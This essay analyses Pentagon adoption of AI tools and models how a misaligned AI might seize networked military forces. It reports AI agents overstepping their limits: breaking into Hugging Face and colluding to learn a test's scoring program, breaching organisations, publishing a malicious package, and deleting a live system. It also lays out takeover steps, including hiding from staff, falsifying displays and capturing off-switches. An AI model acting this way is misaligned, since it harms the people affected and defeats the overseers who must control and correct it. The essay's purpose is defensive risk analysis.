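GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the portal first appeared as an unannounced pop-up, which made some Army staff suspect a hack.

Officials give different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes one who counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, about 500,000 of them using it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer a day later. The 1.7 million figure had been circulating since the start of the month, so it was probably out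 of date.

The portal also lets staff with no programming experience build their own agents. Examples in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* include writing after-action reports and turning images into memos. TechRadar reports that staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, and that the agents handled about 25,000 sessions a day. That is about one session per agent every four days, so many were probably experiments that people seldom reopened. The agents run on unclassified networks, and one that drafts memos there cannot reprogram a drone. But Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, saying that the department will put the most capable models on its secret and top secret networks, where staff handle plans and targets.

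Palantir's Maven Smart System is much closer to operations. It gathers drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports onto a shared map. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes Stanley's public demonstration of the system in March 2026. A user clicks on an object to record it as a detection and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps identify the best weapon. After choosing a plan, the user can start acting on it in the same system.

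*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system's user base is still growing. The Marine Corps used to restrict Maven to certain commands on one secret network, but since 1 October it has opened the system to every command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Each new account is one more that an intruder could steal, though users get access only on networks they have permission to use. DefenseScoop reports that a former senior defence official suspected the hurry had left many security flaws, but the official gave no example.

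Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, or about one every three minutes. That rate alone doesn't show that anyone rushed, since about ten people on duty around the clock could have spent half an hour checking each target. The officials have not said how many people checked the targets or how long they spent. The same former official said that AI was not running the war and thought Stanley's demonstration had misled viewers into believing it was.

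Maven can also influence plans without recommending a target. According to Defense One, Stanley said at a September 2026 conference that the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of ammunition stocks. The Pentagon is working to add supply and readiness data. An AI that understated the number of missiles at one base could steer planners away from using them.

The model underneath Maven has also changed. ArcaMax carried a report in March that Maven had integrated Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using it. *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic in Maven. *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) lists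 the companies whose AI tools the Pentagon agreed in May to use on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (Newsmax, 2026) that relying on one company would have been irresponsible.

A company that supplies the model inside a command system is a potential point of compromise, because a change to the model can change the advice given to every headquarters using it. Having eight suppliers reduces the number of headquarters that one change can affect only if different headquarters use different models.

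### Turning a spoken command into orders

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two companies competing in a Pentagon contest to develop swarm software, apparently the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

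A model that translates an operator's speech into commands can still have some power to retask drones. If an operator says, "Group two, watch the bridge and don't fire," the model has to produce a group number, an area, a task and a weapons setting. If it picks the wrong bridge or drops the restriction on firing, the drones receive an order that the operator didn't give but that came from the operator's account. The log shows nothing unusual unless it also keeps a recording of what the operator said.

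The operator can check the model's order before sending it. But if the model also writes the confirmation message, it may repeat its own mistake, and a misaligned model could describe the order the operator wanted while sending another. A safer design uses a simple, separate program to show the area on a map and the weapons setting, both exactly as the drones will receive them.

If 200 operators with 50 drones each all use the same model to translate their orders, a fault in it could affect orders to all 10,000 drones, whereas a thief with one operator's login can retask only 50. Hidden behaviour in the model might appear only when an order contains a particular phrase or place name, so accurate translations in training exercises would give limited reassurance.

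### Agents on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy networks, began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, saying in October that it was applying agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". A human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work. The command plans to let the agents do more on their own as they prove reliable.

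Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He credited tight limits, since each agent starts with the few permissions of a new human operator. This is a commander's account of his own programme after six months, much of it in a closed test environment.

Project Griffin goes further by letting agents respond to attacks without waiting for a person. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the Army chose Amazon's cloud business and the technology company World Wide Technology to support the project. Army adviser Brandon Pugh said that an existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA.

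That figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter a great deal once an agent can act on them. Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. An agent that disconnected every suspicious machine would do far more damage to the Army than the attackers would. An enemy could also trigger a disconnection by making a drone fleet's command server look infected. The Army could avoid this by requiring a person to approve disconnecting any server that commands vehicles.

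### What each kind of access could give

The table covers public information only, so "none found" doesn't rule out classified examples.

| What the AI does | Power it could give | Human check in place | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests code | Reprogram, if reviewers miss a harmful change | A person must approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions | AI-generated code in Air Force pipelines |
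| Merges code into the official copy | Reprogram, once someone builds and signs that copy | The same rule for critical functions; otherwise each organisation decides | None found |
| Reviews code | Help a harmful version through | An official still decides whether to accept the risk | The Army's Project Gatekeeper |
| Runs the build | Reprogram without changing the source code | General rules for protecting pipelines; none found specifically for AI | None found |
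| Recommends orders | Retask, as far as commanders accept its advice | A commander decides | Maven |
| Translates orders | Retask, within the operator's authority | The operator, though no published procedure was found | OpenAI's reported role in the swarm trial |
| Issues orders | Retask | A Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions | None found in a headquarters; Shield AI says its software reassigned drones' targets in a test |
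| Defends the network | Disable, by cutting machines off; more if it has administrators' rights | As of October 2026, a person oversees all of the agents' work | Army Cyber Command's agents |

Merging and building, the two software tasks with no known example, would bring an AI closest to reprogramming a fleet. An agent working from the command line can do both if a developer's account allows it, so the only safeguard is often a setting on that account. An agent that writes a change, merges it and starts the build also removes two points at which a person would otherwise have looked at the change.

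### Agents that exceeded their permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR (2026) investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

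The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An army that relied on an agent's owner to report the agent's misconduct could face a similar delay.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports a second case, in which Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One model published a malicious Python package in a public repository, and it ran on 15 systems after other people installed it.

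The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the same kind of behaviour in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked a software supply chain outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking. If the same rates held over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 97 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol.

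These rates do not apply directly to a military coding assistant. The agents in the tests had hacking tasks, unlike an assistant repairing a radio program. Astra also runs with the classifiers switched on for public users. Secret military networks have no ordinary internet connection, so an agent on one could not have reached Hugging Face. In a fleet that requires three human signatures, a corrupted package would still have to get past the signers.

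Some military settings are closer to the tests, however. Army Cyber Command wants agents that can attack, so their instructions would be more like those in the tests than an ordinary developer's would be. Military customers may also want fewer safeguards. Il Foglio reports that officials accused Anthropic of jeopardising the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because Claude's internal safeguards were triggered. Agents that are meant to be isolated may also not be, as OpenAI's agents showed.

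An agent can also do great harm within its permissions. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed wrongly configured access permissions and denied that the AI was at fault. Either way, the agent was able to delete a live system. A drone force could guard against this by not letting agents change live command or update servers.

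### AI that finds flaws and checks releases

The same skills help defenders. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the results of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used free software and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes per task on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest used source code and known types of flaw, which is easier than examining a weapon whose vendor won't share its code, but AI models have improved a great deal since.

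Faster work also shortens the time during which an enemy can exploit a known flaw. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick says an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. This is a developer's figure for a single task, but even half that saving would help a unit short of specialists.

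AI could be most useful for checks that people rarely have time to do, such as comparing each release package with its public source. That comparison would have exposed the extra instructions the XZ Utils attacker added to the release. A model could read the differences for every package in a fleet's software and flag unusual ones for a person to review.

The risk is low if the checking model can only flag problems. A misaligned checker might delay a good package or not flag a bad one, but it could not put software on a drone. Allowing it to approve packages in place of a person would remove that protection. It would also help if the checking model and the model that wrote the code came from different companies, although such models often make the same mistakes.

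Pugh argues more broadly that the Army's defenders need AI because enemies will use it whatever rules the Army sets. This is a strong reason to use AI to search for flaws and detect intruders, but a weaker reason to let agents merge code or issue orders, since a defender can match an enemy's speed in finding flaws without giving up control of releases.

### Automation bias

Most of the checks in the table depend on a person who can reject a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on such advice, either by following a wrong suggestion or by missing a problem the machine did not flag.

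Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, measured this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark, identified it as an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot agree or disagree. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

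When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time. The university reported that their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. They were not soldiers and had only glimpsed each picture, so a trained analyst with time to look again should do better. But the pressure in a real headquarters could be greater.

The experiment casts doubt on the common remedy of having reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to the machine. Recording the first answer remains useful, because a second person can then check every case where the reviewer changed their mind.

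Suppose an AI makes ten bad recommendations and a reviewer relying on his own judgment would catch seven. If he defers to the AI on two-thirds of those, he stops only about two. Requiring three such reviewers to approve each recommendation would stop between five and six, provided they decide independently.

Reliable software can make this worse. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing partly on 14 interviews with specialists, found that as agents prove useful, people check their output less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. A misaligned AI could deliberately perform well to earn this kind of trust.

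Training can help people recognise the problem, but it has to keep up with the software. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, published by the U.S. Army, quotes the head of Maven training at one Army centre, who said the Army was fielding the system "so fast" that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The centre's instructors were developing an eight-hour course for operators. A short course can teach operators how to use the system, and including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in the exercises would also show how often they approve them.

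## Does networked command make it easier for a rogue AI to seize forces?

An armed force that gives AI systems access to its code, maps and networks also gives a misaligned AI a place to start. To get from there to control of weapons, the AI would need five things to go its way:

1. It gains control of a node.
2. The node lets it reprogram or retask vehicles.
3. Nobody notices in time.
4. The vehicles it reaches are enough to matter.
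5. People can neither take the vehicles back nor defeat them.

If each step had a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would succeed about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent a step, it would succeed about a third of the time. Nobody can measure these chances, but the arithmetic shows why people who disagree modestly about each step can disagree widely about the whole plan.

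Putting forces under a common command helps a rogue AI by increasing the number of vehicles that one node can reach, but it also gives the owners more ways to notice and undo a seizure.

### A report about human plotters

The most developed version of the argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report is mainly about coups by people rather than by AI acting on its own. A coup normally needs soldiers, who may refuse to take part, and Forethought worries that a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could replace them with machines that won't refuse. The report describes three dangers, all of which assume AI far more capable than today's. Military AI might put one leader's orders above the law, it might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or a few people might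 have sole access to the best AI for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

Secret loyalty applies most directly to a misaligned AI. Inspectors face the same problem whether an AI serves a secret master or its own aims, because in both cases it behaves well until it has a chance to act. Obedience to one leader applies differently, since an AI that can send orders in the leader's name controls everything the leader controls. Sole access applies least, because defenders may have equally skilled AI, perhaps even copies of the same model, although copies might share the original's aims.

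Forethought also describes how the two threats could combine. Plotters could stage a successful coup with an AI they don't realise is misaligned, and the AI could then take power from them. The plotters would already have given it the weapons, so it would not have to break into any systems. An obviously misaligned AI is less likely to get this chance.

### Gaining a node

AI agents have already broken into real organisations during tests, as in the Hugging Face incident. Forethought gives two reasons why a much more capable AI might get into many military systems at once. With a large lead in hacking skill, it could find flaws in many different systems before anyone else did. Military systems might also share flaws, because one developer's AI might help design most of them and reuse the same techniques and code. An AI used for design could also plant flaws on purpose. That may be easier than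 hiding disloyalty in the weapons themselves, since inspectors are likely to examine a weapon more closely than the tools used to design it.

But defenders can use the same skills. Forethought recommends using powerful hacking AI to secure AI developers, governments and essential infrastructure before releasing it widely. This is good advice if the AI is trustworthy, but a misaligned AI would know about every flaw it had found and might not report them all.

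Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys legitimately but that then exceeds its limits. They judge that today's systems have not fully shown the abilities an escape would require, whereas a legitimately deployed agent needs only abilities that already exist. The legitimately deployed agent is therefore the more plausible threat to an army. But legitimate access usually covers one narrow function, so the nodes an AI can most easily gain often have the least power over vehicles.

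### From the node to the vehicles

Networking matters most at this step, because an AI that controls a command server can retask every force that takes orders from that server.

The vehicles are also less likely than soldiers to object. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that a soldier ordered to strike the coordinates of his own base will suspect a mistake, whereas a weapon following its program lacks the context to judge the order.

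How much power an AI gains by taking over the command server depends on the fleet's design. If each vehicle checks that several people have approved an order and enforces its own limits, the AI may achieve little.

Forethought proposes a different kind of check, training the weapons' own AI to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders. One difficulty is that an AI trained on the letter of the law might accept a loophole that a human officer would reject, and plotters with powerful AI advisers could search for such loopholes. Another difficulty arises only when the threat is the AI itself. A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones, so its judgement becomes one more thing that could be misaligned. An army has reason to want weapons with judgement if it distrusts its generals, but simple limits that the AI cannot change if it distrusts the AI. Most armies should worry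 somewhat about both, and fixed limits on where and when the weapons can operate are useful in either case.

### Time before anyone notices

Outsiders are unlikely to give an army much warning of a rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that public information could not reveal, in real time or with high confidence, that an AI was operating outside human control. They thought the most reliable clue was network traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models, but a model running inside a closed military network would send no such traffic. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed cases on which to test their methods.

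The staff on duty may also be slow to understand what they are seeing. Scharre gives two examples from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and the engineers on the ground took 17 minutes to find the cause of their trouble, even though the astronauts had heard a bang. Nobody was trying to mislead these people, whereas an AI in the command software could falsify the display. Staff may also have little time to respond, since the KA-SAT attackers took only about 45 minutes to knock out most of the modems they disabled.

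A rogue AI can hide while it prepares to seize a fleet, but anyone nearby can see armed drones taking off for the wrong place. It therefore needs a long period of secrecy and then a head start of minutes or hours once the drones launch.

Staying hidden for a long period is harder for a rogue AI when forces are separate, because each force has its own staff who might find it. Suppose each force's staff have a 1 percent chance per day of doing so. An AI hiding in one network for 30 days remains undiscovered with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If it must hide in ten separate networks at once, the probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To match that, the staff of a single network would have to be about ten times as likely to find the AI each day. They might be, since they could afford better tools and would see odd events in several places at once, but no published figures settle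 the question.

### How much force is enough

Forethought argues that a plotter could seize power by controlling only part of the military. It cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which involved very few troops. The rest of the armed forces did not stop the sixty soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, or the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

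In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan raised the objection that if one side has a third of an army and the other has two-thirds, the larger side should win. Davidson replied that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their comrades and to end up on the winning side. Plotters who seize important buildings and announce on the radio that the army supports them can make the outcome look settled. Soldiers who would rather keep the old government don't know how many others feel the same, and speaking up is dangerous. Davidson thought that in an automated army, controlling 10 percent of the systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

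This reasoning works less well for an AI acting for itself. Soldiers in past coups expected to live under a new government run by people they knew something about. An AI that openly claimed power would give almost everyone a reason to resist, and each soldier could assume that others felt the same. The AI would have a better chance if it worked through a human ally or forged orders that made the seizure look like an ordinary political dispute.

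Some coups also fail after they appear to have succeeded. Forethought cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in February 1964 (it gives the year as 1963). French troops restored M'Ba within about two days. An AI that seized one country's forces might likewise have to face another country's.

The kind of weapon matters as well as the number. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's armament and targets, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. He advises militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in operation at one time. Drones in crates therefore add nothing to the total until a crew unpacks them. Ten thousand one-way attack drones could cause a catastrophe with one strike each,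 but they could not guard a ministry or hold a city afterwards.

Forethought conceded in April 2025 that existing military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. That still looks right in late 2026. American deliveries this year were mostly defences against drones, and soldiers still launch and maintain most of the attack drones in use. The claim would no longer hold if armies fielded large numbers of reusable armed robots that needed few people to keep them running. It is also limited to taking over a country, and an AI could do irreversible harm with far fewer vehicles than that would require. A few hundred drones could kill a government's leaders or start a war.

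### Taking the vehicles back

When Scharre wrote, supervised weapons that could fire without waiting for human approval were on crewed ships, bases and ground vehicles, where operators had wired connections and could walk over and shut the weapons down. He warned that remote supervisors can control the weapons only through software, so a single intrusion could both cause wrongful attacks and lock the supervisors out. Nearly all supervision of an uncrewed fleet is remote.

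The weapons' rules for losing contact could make a takeover worse. Under the rule Scharre calls "fail-deadly", a weapon that loses its link may attack new targets without human approval, so an AI that had corrupted the weapon's targeting would gain by cutting the link. Even a weapon that did not fire would be a problem if it ignored commands, since troops would have to avoid it like a minefield.

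But uncrewed weapons soon need people to service or replace them. Scharre gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches an area for enemy radars and crashes into one. It can fly for more than two and a half hours, and its owners may be unable to recall it during that time, but they can stop launching more. Small quadcopters run out of power much sooner, and soldiers can refuse to recharge and rearm the reusable ones once they know an AI has taken control. An AI that controls 2,500 drones but no crews, depots or factories would probably have hours or days to achieve something permanent.

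Armed forces have a reason unrelated to rogue AI to keep humans in the chain of decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* observes that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than people could intervene. Keeping an operator in charge of each attack to prevent such accidents also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to seize the weapons.

### The case for staying connected

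If a military cuts the link between a weapon and its controllers to keep hackers out, the controllers can no longer recall the weapon. Scharre calls cutting the link "a strange choice" and expects it to reduce the chance of an intrusion somewhat but increase the damage from a successful one by much more.

Suppose an intruder has a 2 percent chance of capturing a group of 100 linked drones, and the owners can then recall 90 of them. The average loss is 0.2 drones. If cutting the link halves the chance of capture but makes recall impossible, the average loss is 1 drone, five times as many. In this example, the link is worth having as long as the owners can recall more than half the drones. If the intruder also controls the recall channel, the linked group loses 2 drones on average, twice as many as without the link.

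The best evidence for the value of human intervention comes from the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the operator accepted the identification, and the battery shot down the aircraft, killing its crew. On 2 April another battery reacted to a false missile track and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Two of the system's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The human check had failed, but people could still halt the system after each mistake. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

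His argument supports linking each weapon to a responsible person, which doesn't require a network joining the whole fleet. A platoon leader with a short-range radio can recall 40 drones without any connection to headquarters.

The case for a fleet-wide network has to rest on its other benefits. One is that the owners can compare events in different places. If drones in three regions receive the same odd order within a minute, each region's staff may assume a local fault, but someone watching all three will suspect an attack. The owners can also repair flaws faster over a network, which matters more if an AI can find and exploit new ones quickly.

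A single command can also concentrate scarce skill. An army with 100 good security specialists can put all of them in one centre instead of ten in each of ten forces. The US Navy's submarines offer some evidence that a small, strict community can control a dangerous technology. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced the SUBSAFE safety programme. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that many military communities could apply such standards to autonomous weapons. If he is right, that is a reason to give the job to one strong centre, although SUBSAFE protected submarines against accidents, not against intruders trying to defeat the safeguards.

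Forethought considers the same tradeoff in asking whether a country should merge its AI developers into one project. A single project could invest more in safety and secure its models better, including against AI systems that might try to copy themselves out. But every agency would depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or shared flaw would affect all of them. Forethought leans against merging unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

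### Ten separate forces or one command

A simple calculation shows when one well-defended command is better than many weaker ones. Suppose the ten isolated systems from the earlier comparison are equal forces, and a misaligned AI has an independent 5 percent chance of seizing each. Now suppose one command with much better defences controls all ten. The AI has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing that command, but would get all ten forces if it succeeded.

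The comparison depends on how many forces the AI needs. The middle column adds a 1 percent chance that all ten separate forces share a flaw that lets the AI seize them all.

| Forces the AI must seize | Ten separate forces | Ten separate forces with a 1% shared flaw | One command |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | 41% | 0.5% |
| At least three | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| At least four | 0.10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
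| At least five | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

If an AI needs only three forces for a takeover, a single command carries less than half the risk of separate forces. Separate forces are safer if it needs four or more, and if it needs five, the single command is nearly 80 times as dangerous. Whether Davidson's 10 percent is realistic therefore affects how an army should organise itself. If a small fraction of the force is enough, an army should first prevent any seizure, which favours strong defences at one centre. If an AI would need half the force, dividing the force is the better protection.

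A flaw shared by all ten forces removes the advantage of separating them and leaves them less secure than a single command, whether the AI needs to seize three of them or five. This may be true of forces that have separate headquarters but run the same autonomy software, because common-mode failures can result from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

### What the comparison leaves out

The single command might contain the same flaw. If the 0.5 percent covers only its other weaknesses, the 1 percent flaw raises its risk to about 1.5 percent. The single command is then still safer if the AI needs only three forces (1.5 percent against 2.1 percent), but again more dangerous if the AI needs five (1.5 percent against 1.0 percent). An army that wants to centralise because its forces share software should therefore check whether the central command would use that software too.

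The table also treats the attempts to seize the ten forces as independent, but all ten would face the same AI, and nobody would know in advance how capable it was. If there is an even chance that the AI is too weak to seize any force and an even chance that it can seize each with probability 10 percent, the average chance per force is still 5 percent. But the chance of losing at least five forces rises from 0.006 percent to 0.08 percent, about 13 times as high, and the chance of losing at least three rises from 1.2 to 3.5 percent. The single command's figure does not change, because an even chance of 0 or 1 percent still averages 0.5 percent. Uncertainty about the AI's capability therefore weakens the case for separate forces.

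The advantage of separate forces shrinks further if an AI can wait, and it can disappear if nobody looks for intruders. Suppose the probabilities are yearly and an AI stays hidden in any force it enters. After ten years, it has a 40 percent chance of being in any given one of the ten forces and a 37 percent chance of being in at least five, while the risk for the single command is only about 5 percent. If the owners of the separate forces remove every intruder each year, their ten-year risk of losing five at once stays at about 0.06 percent.

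Seizing a command is useful to the AI only until the owners take it back, and the owners of a single network may be better placed to do that. But to match the risk of losing five separate forces, they would need to retake the command in time in about 99 cases out of 100.

Separate commands also leave defenders more to fight with after a seizure. If an AI takes three of ten separate forces, the other seven can fight it, whereas if it takes a single networked command, the defenders have only what was outside the network, such as crewed aircraft, infantry and allies. The larger the share of its strength an army puts under one command, the less it has left to fight back with.

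Finally, the 0.5 percent risk for central command is the figure an army is most likely to get wrong. Scharre recalls Richard Feynman's finding that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risk and managers the lower. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so even the engineers' figure was slightly optimistic. The officials who run a central command would have similar reasons to underestimate its risk. If the true risk were ten times their estimate, or 5 percent, the separate forces would be safer whether the AI needed to seize three of them or five, even with the shared flaw.

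### Remedies for plotters, applied to an AI

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single provider could stage a coup by corrupting its own products. The weapons makers should also use AI from different developers, because otherwise one developer's model could corrupt the products of every company that used it.

Buying weapons from several companies also protects against a misaligned AI, but only if the uncorrupted weapons can act against the corrupted ones. Davidson told Filan that 10 percent of the weapons could be enough if the rest did nothing. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's weapons, an AI that corrupted one company's share would hold twice that. Someone must therefore have the authority to order the other 80 percent to act, through a command system that the AI does not also control. Designers often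 make weapons stop when orders conflict, which would leave the corrupted fifth unopposed.

Forethought also wants no single person to direct enough military AI for a coup, and suggests two ways to prevent it. In one, junior officers each command a small group of weapons, and a general can reach a large number only through those officers. In the other, a large group can act together, but several officials must approve its orders. Bigger changes in its objectives would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones.

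Both arrangements also reduce what an AI gains by stealing one account. If the single command acts only when three separate headquarters approve, and the AI has an independent 5 percent chance of controlling each, its chance of controlling all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. That is one-fortieth of the 0.5 percent in the table. The benefit can disappear if all three rely on the same AI adviser, as it can with people who sign software. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the advice system that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Junior officers who might have refused an illegal order could give in for the same reason.

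A third proposal is a remote off-switch, under human control and built from fixed code that does not depend on the weapon's neural network. This is particularly useful against a misaligned AI, because an AI on board cannot reinterpret a switch that bypasses it. But a switch that stops the whole fleet is itself a single point of compromise, since anyone who captures it can disable the fleet. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the plotter disables some of the military's systems and uses the rest. A captured switch would let the plotter disable systems, but not use them.

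An army could give each region its own shutdown switch. If a fleet of 10,000 drones were split evenly among four regions, someone who captured one switch could stop only 2,500. The army could also let every headquarters see where all the drones were and what orders they had received, but allow each to stop or retask only the drones in its own region. This would preserve the warning that a shared picture provides, while an AI that captured one headquarters could redirect only that region's drones. But commanders would lose the ability to quickly mass drones from several regions against one attack, which is a large part of what the planners of networked forces wanted.
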